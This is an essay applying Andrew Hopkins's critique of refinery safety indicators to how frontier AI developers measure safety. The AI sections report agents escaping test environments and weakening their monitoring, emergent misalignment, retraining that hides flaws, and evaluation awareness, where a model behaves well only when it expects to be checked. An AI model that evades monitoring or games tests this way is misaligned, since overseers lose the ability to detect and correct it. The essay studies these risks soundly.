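The Baker panel recommended tying a significant part of refinery managers' pay to process safety. Hopkins agrees, but warns that once an indicator has consequences, people have a reason to manage the indicator rather than the hazard. Type A measures are the most vulnerable to this. A manager judged by the number of people trained can shorten the course, and one judged by the number of audit actions closed can close them carelessly. Neither has to lie, whereas understating equipment failures takes some dishonesty, so Hopkins thinks failure rates are safer to reward.

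He may be too confident about that. Many failures are recorded only if someone reports them. After a furnace fire in 2004, BP's own investigators wrote that the incentives at Texas City "may encourage hiding mistakes". A bonus for fewer leaks could make this worse, unless instruments record the leaks automatically. People can also argue over definitions. The Baker panel listed nine kinds of event that should count as a fire, including soot inside a distillation tower and a shorted 120-volt switch, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin.

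Hopkins recommends giving senior managers goals that fit what each of them controls. A personnel manager can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that safety-critical jobs have enough staff. These goals don't need a numerical measure, since a superior can judge how far the manager has met them.

### What the industry adopted

The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard for process safety indicators. In April 2010, API released Recommended Practice 754, which has four tiers of indicators. Tier 1 covers the most serious losses of containment and Tier 2 lesser ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as a process going outside its safe limits, and Tier 4 covers safety work such as inspections and training. The first two tiers are suitable for nationwide public reporting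 and the other two are for use inside each plant, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

In Hopkins's terms, Tiers 1 and 2 are type C and Tier 4 is largely type A. The split between public and internal use also fits his point about scale, because an industry has enough serious releases to count but a single plant seldom does.

That same month, on 20 April, the Deepwater Horizon exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 people and injured 17, according to CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Hopkins (2011) writes in *Management Walks Arounds* that four senior visitors had flown to the rig about seven hours before the blowout, and that there were already signs that oil and gas were forcing their way up the well. Insurance Journal reports that company officials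 had come partly to commend the crew for having no lost-time incidents. In the journal article *Management walk-arounds*, Hopkins argues that visitors too often focus on "slips, trips and falls" when they should ask about the hazards that can destroy the rig.

In 2021 API published a third edition of its standard, which requires companies to weight events by severity and extends data collection to chemical plants outside the petroleum industry. The following year the CSB accepted the standard as an alternative to the one it had asked for. BP now tracks fires, losses of containment, gas releases, oil spills and overdue inspections.

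In its 2025 review, the CSB counts the use of such indicators among the industry's significant advances but gives no figures on whether plants that use them have fewer major accidents. A low Tier 1 count at one plant can also mislead, much as five quiet years at Longford can.

Of the CSB's 26 recommendations after Texas City, one was still open in 2025. In it, the CSB asked OSHA to require companies to review the effect on process safety before they reorganise, change staffing levels or cut budgets.

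## Judging frontier AI safety by everyday harms

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the numbers used to judge them are everyday harm metrics, which resemble an injury rate because they measure frequent, limited harms from AI in use or in routine tests. Examples are the share of harmful requests a model answers and the number of AI incidents in the news. By analogy with Longford, a developer could bring these numbers close to zero and still have poor control of its major hazards. Its model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act against the developer's wishes in a way that nobody can reverse.

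No published work appears to apply Hopkins's argument to AI developers by name, so the analogy still needs to be tested. The closest match is *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and written by an engineer who used to assess risks at Esso's parent company, now called ExxonMobil. The essay distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice during normal work, from hidden ones, which may go unnoticed until an emergency. A flat tyre is evident, while a flat spare is hidden. Everyday harm metrics mostly count evident failures. If a chatbot insults customers, they complain and the developer can fix it, but a monitoring system that would miss a model copying itself to another server could stay broken for a long time.

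### What developers test

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers both everyday harms and catastrophic hazards. On everyday harms, the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. It rarely refused benign requests. On catastrophic hazards, Anthropic treated the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. It also judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

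The tests behind such judgements are very different from a refusal score. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work on a hard biology problem with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons.

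OpenAI runs tests of this kind too. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that the company strengthened the model's protections as a result. Frontier developers therefore measure more than everyday harms. OpenAI also acted on its result, whereas BP did not act on its figures for losses of containment. No AI executive has publicly admitted, as a BP vice-president did, that good everyday numbers were a reason not to intervene. There is no comparable evidence in AI that such numbers distract managers from catastrophe.

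Measuring the right hazard doesn't guarantee measuring it well. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology but complains that nobody knows what score would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Outsiders are more likely than developers to make Esso's mistake. Customers and journalists see a chatbot's everyday behavior and read about its failures in the news, but they seldom see how well a developer contains its most capable agents. A regulator that used counts of reported incidents to choose which developers to inspect would repeat the error OSHA made with refineries.

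### What the everyday numbers are worth

Some everyday scores are already close to perfect. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, scored 99.78 per cent on a standard test of harmful requests, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. The commentary calls the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between good models. That score leaves 22 failures in 10,000 requests. Halving that number would be a real improvement, but only on the kinds of request in the test.

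In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). They found that 170 (81 per cent) test only for risks their designers defined in advance. Another 33 test for new forms of known problems, and only 2 test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 of the 210 specify which risks they leave out.

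Benchmark scores often don't reflect severity, and neither does an injury rate. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks, or 79 per cent, rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of each of two kinds of harmful request. If one kind makes up 1 in 100 of all requests and the other 1 in 100,000, the model will answer 1,000 of the first kind and one of the second in every two million requests. This measure accounts for frequency but not severity. If the rarer requests are about nerve gas, a single answer could matter more than all the others together.

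The review supports Hopkins only in part. A predefined risk can also be catastrophic. Engineers knew long before the Longford explosion, for example, that cold steel turns brittle. The percentages also give an obscure benchmark the same weight as one every developer uses.

Raw counts of AI incidents have a more basic problem than injury rates, which are at least measured against hours worked. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI and how often that use causes harm. If reported incidents double while use triples, the rate of reported incidents per use falls by a third.

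Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked the AI Incident Database's count of driverless-car incidents, which relies on the press, against better data from California. The state requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

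They then used each series to sort the months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the mismatch may come from the small numbers, and part from reporters ignoring minor bumps, so the press may still be a fair guide to the worst crashes. Even a perfect count of everyday incidents would not answer Hopkins's objection, because it would still mostly measure everyday hazards rather than the risk of catastrophe.

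### Counting failures of controls

Hopkins's three types of indicator carry over fairly easily to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools:

- **Type A**, safety work done: the share of new models that the developer tests for dangerous capabilities before its own staff start using them.
- **Type B**, failures found by that work: the share of staged rogue actions that the monitoring system misses in a drill.
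- **Type C**, failures in use: the number of times an agent gets out of the environment meant to hold it, or weakens the monitoring meant to watch it.

Hopkins's Type A indicators, which measure whether routine safety activities are carried out, are as easy to game in AI development as in a refinery. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters to argue that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe.

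Type C now has real examples. In 2026 developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments and, in some cases, weakened the monitoring around them. These events may be the closest AI equivalent to losses of containment, since a control failed in use and other controls, or luck, prevented something worse. Anthropic responded roughly as Hopkins would want. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

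The match is imperfect. An escape during a test may reveal less about ordinary use if the tester invited aggressive behaviour by telling the agent to hack a practice target. A useful rate would also need an agreed definition of an escape and a denominator, perhaps hours of agent work. And an agent that weakens its monitoring also makes its next failure harder to record, whereas escaping gas does not switch off the gas detector. A fall in type C events could therefore mean either better control or worse detection.

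### When small and large failures share a cause

Hopkins's argument relies on falls and gas releases having mostly different causes. In an AI model, though, one flaw in training might cause both minor and serious misbehaviour.

Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence of such a link in 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

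If flaws often spread like this, everyday misbehaviour would be a real warning of worse, and it would be wrong to say that everyday harms and catastrophe risk are unrelated in AI. A good everyday score could still be poor evidence of safety. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious flaw from training. In everyday tests, 60 of the flawed models misbehave, and so do 45 of the 900 sound ones:

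| | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehave in everyday tests | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Pass | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

In this example, a failure is alarming, and a pass cuts the chance of a flaw by more than half. But if the developers retrain the 105 failing models until they pass, and the retraining hides flaws without removing them, all 1,000 models will pass while 100 are still flawed. A pass would then be no evidence that a model is sound. MIRI's engineer has a similar fear, that training a model to pass tests for deception can also make it better at deceiving. The value of a pass after retraining therefore depends on whether retraining removes such flaws or only their visible signs.

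Everyday scores also combine different hazards. Helping with a question about a dangerous pathogen is closely related to a catastrophe, like the small gas leak in Hale's argument, but explaining how to grow cannabis hardly is. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. An overall average could hide both changes, so a developer that wants early warning should report each category separately.

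The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the analogy in another way. She distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. On this account, everyday AI harms are part of the catastrophe, unlike minor workplace injuries, which do not accumulate into an explosion.

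That is a good reason to track everyday harms, though not necessarily as a rate. If the rate of harm per use halves while use grows tenfold, total harm is five times as large. A developer could report steady progress while the danger Kasirzadeh describes grew.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a heat exchanger, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and a model with this ability could behave well only when it expects someone to check.

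Both companies acknowledge the problem. In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to take evaluation awareness into account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

This makes AI developers' position worse than the one Hopkins described. BP could have learned more about its explosion risk by paying attention to different numbers. If an AI developer switches from measuring everyday harms to testing for catastrophic behaviour, the model may recognise those tests as well. Technicians at Texas City could have tested the drum alarm properly by filling the drum with liquid, but AI testers have to make a test so realistic that the model doesn't recognise it as one, and they can't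 be sure they have succeeded.

Evaluation awareness makes failures in real use more valuable as evidence, since a model has less reason to think that real work is a test. But a record without failures in real use isn't conclusive evidence of safety, because a model that misbehaves only when the stakes are high enough might do nothing wrong in years of routine work.

### Knowing which controls matter

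A company has to know which controls are meant to prevent a disaster before it can count the ones that fail. Refinery engineers can trace the sequence that led to the explosion at Texas City and name a control for each step. AI developers have no agreed list of accident sequences from which to identify controls.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) explains why such a list may be hard to write. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the sensor had to do and in what conditions, and understood it well enough to predict that it would work. They compared those predictions with detailed measurements from many tests.

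Byrnes contrasts this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. If such a system founded and ran a company for years, nobody could specify in advance what it should be doing on a given day. Nobody could safely rehearse the moment it first had the chance to seize power, either. Byrnes still thinks the problem requires engineering at least this rigorous, but admits not knowing how to achieve it.

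One reader replied that engineers need to specify only the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that make those outcomes possible. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed such a method, called STAMP, for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. It doesn't need a long record of past accidents. Byrnes had already answered a similar objection in the essay, arguing that nobody understands AI well enough to be confident that a system will obey even a simple prohibition such as "don't break the law" in new situations.

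In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic makes a start by assessing particular pathways through which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and what might stop it. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, in which safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. A developer can count breaches of its controls, but it has much less basis than a refinery operator for thinking they are the right ones.

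Not knowing how a catastrophe would unfold is a serious obstacle to applying Hopkins's remedy to AI, but it is no reason to trust everyday harm metrics, which measure something else.

### Critics of the focus on catastrophe

Some researchers draw on the same accident literature and reach a very different view of AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take the title of their paper, *Unsafe at any AUC*, from Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. They criticise equating benchmark results with safety, which they say depends on the whole system of people, incentives and technology around a model. They also point out that accidents prove a system unsafe but their absence does not prove it safe, and Hopkins could agree with both points.

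One of their examples shows how a metric can mislead even about everyday harm. An American healthcare model used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Because less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

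Kroll and colleagues dispute the analogy's assumption about what counts as the major hazard. They reject the idea of existential risk from hypothetical future AI and want safety work to concentrate on harms happening now, especially to marginalised groups. They reverse Hopkins's claim about distraction, because they think talk of apocalypse draws attention away from how real systems fail.

The objection has some force. Hopkins wrote about explosions, which everyone agreed were possible, whereas no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that worries developers. If such an event were impossible, everyday harms would be most of what there was to measure. But some of the hazards come from systems that already exist. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it has already released, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems when given the right tools and access.

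Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, its harms will probably resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. They prefer to address catastrophic risks through resilience. On that view, much of the protection depends on organizations other than the developer, for instance on how quickly hospitals and banks repair their software, and no test of a model can measure that protection.

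Refineries are also a normal technology, however, and they sometimes explode. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about which AI hazards deserve attention and who should control them, but someone would still have to check those controls directly, because a low rate of everyday harm would not show that they work.
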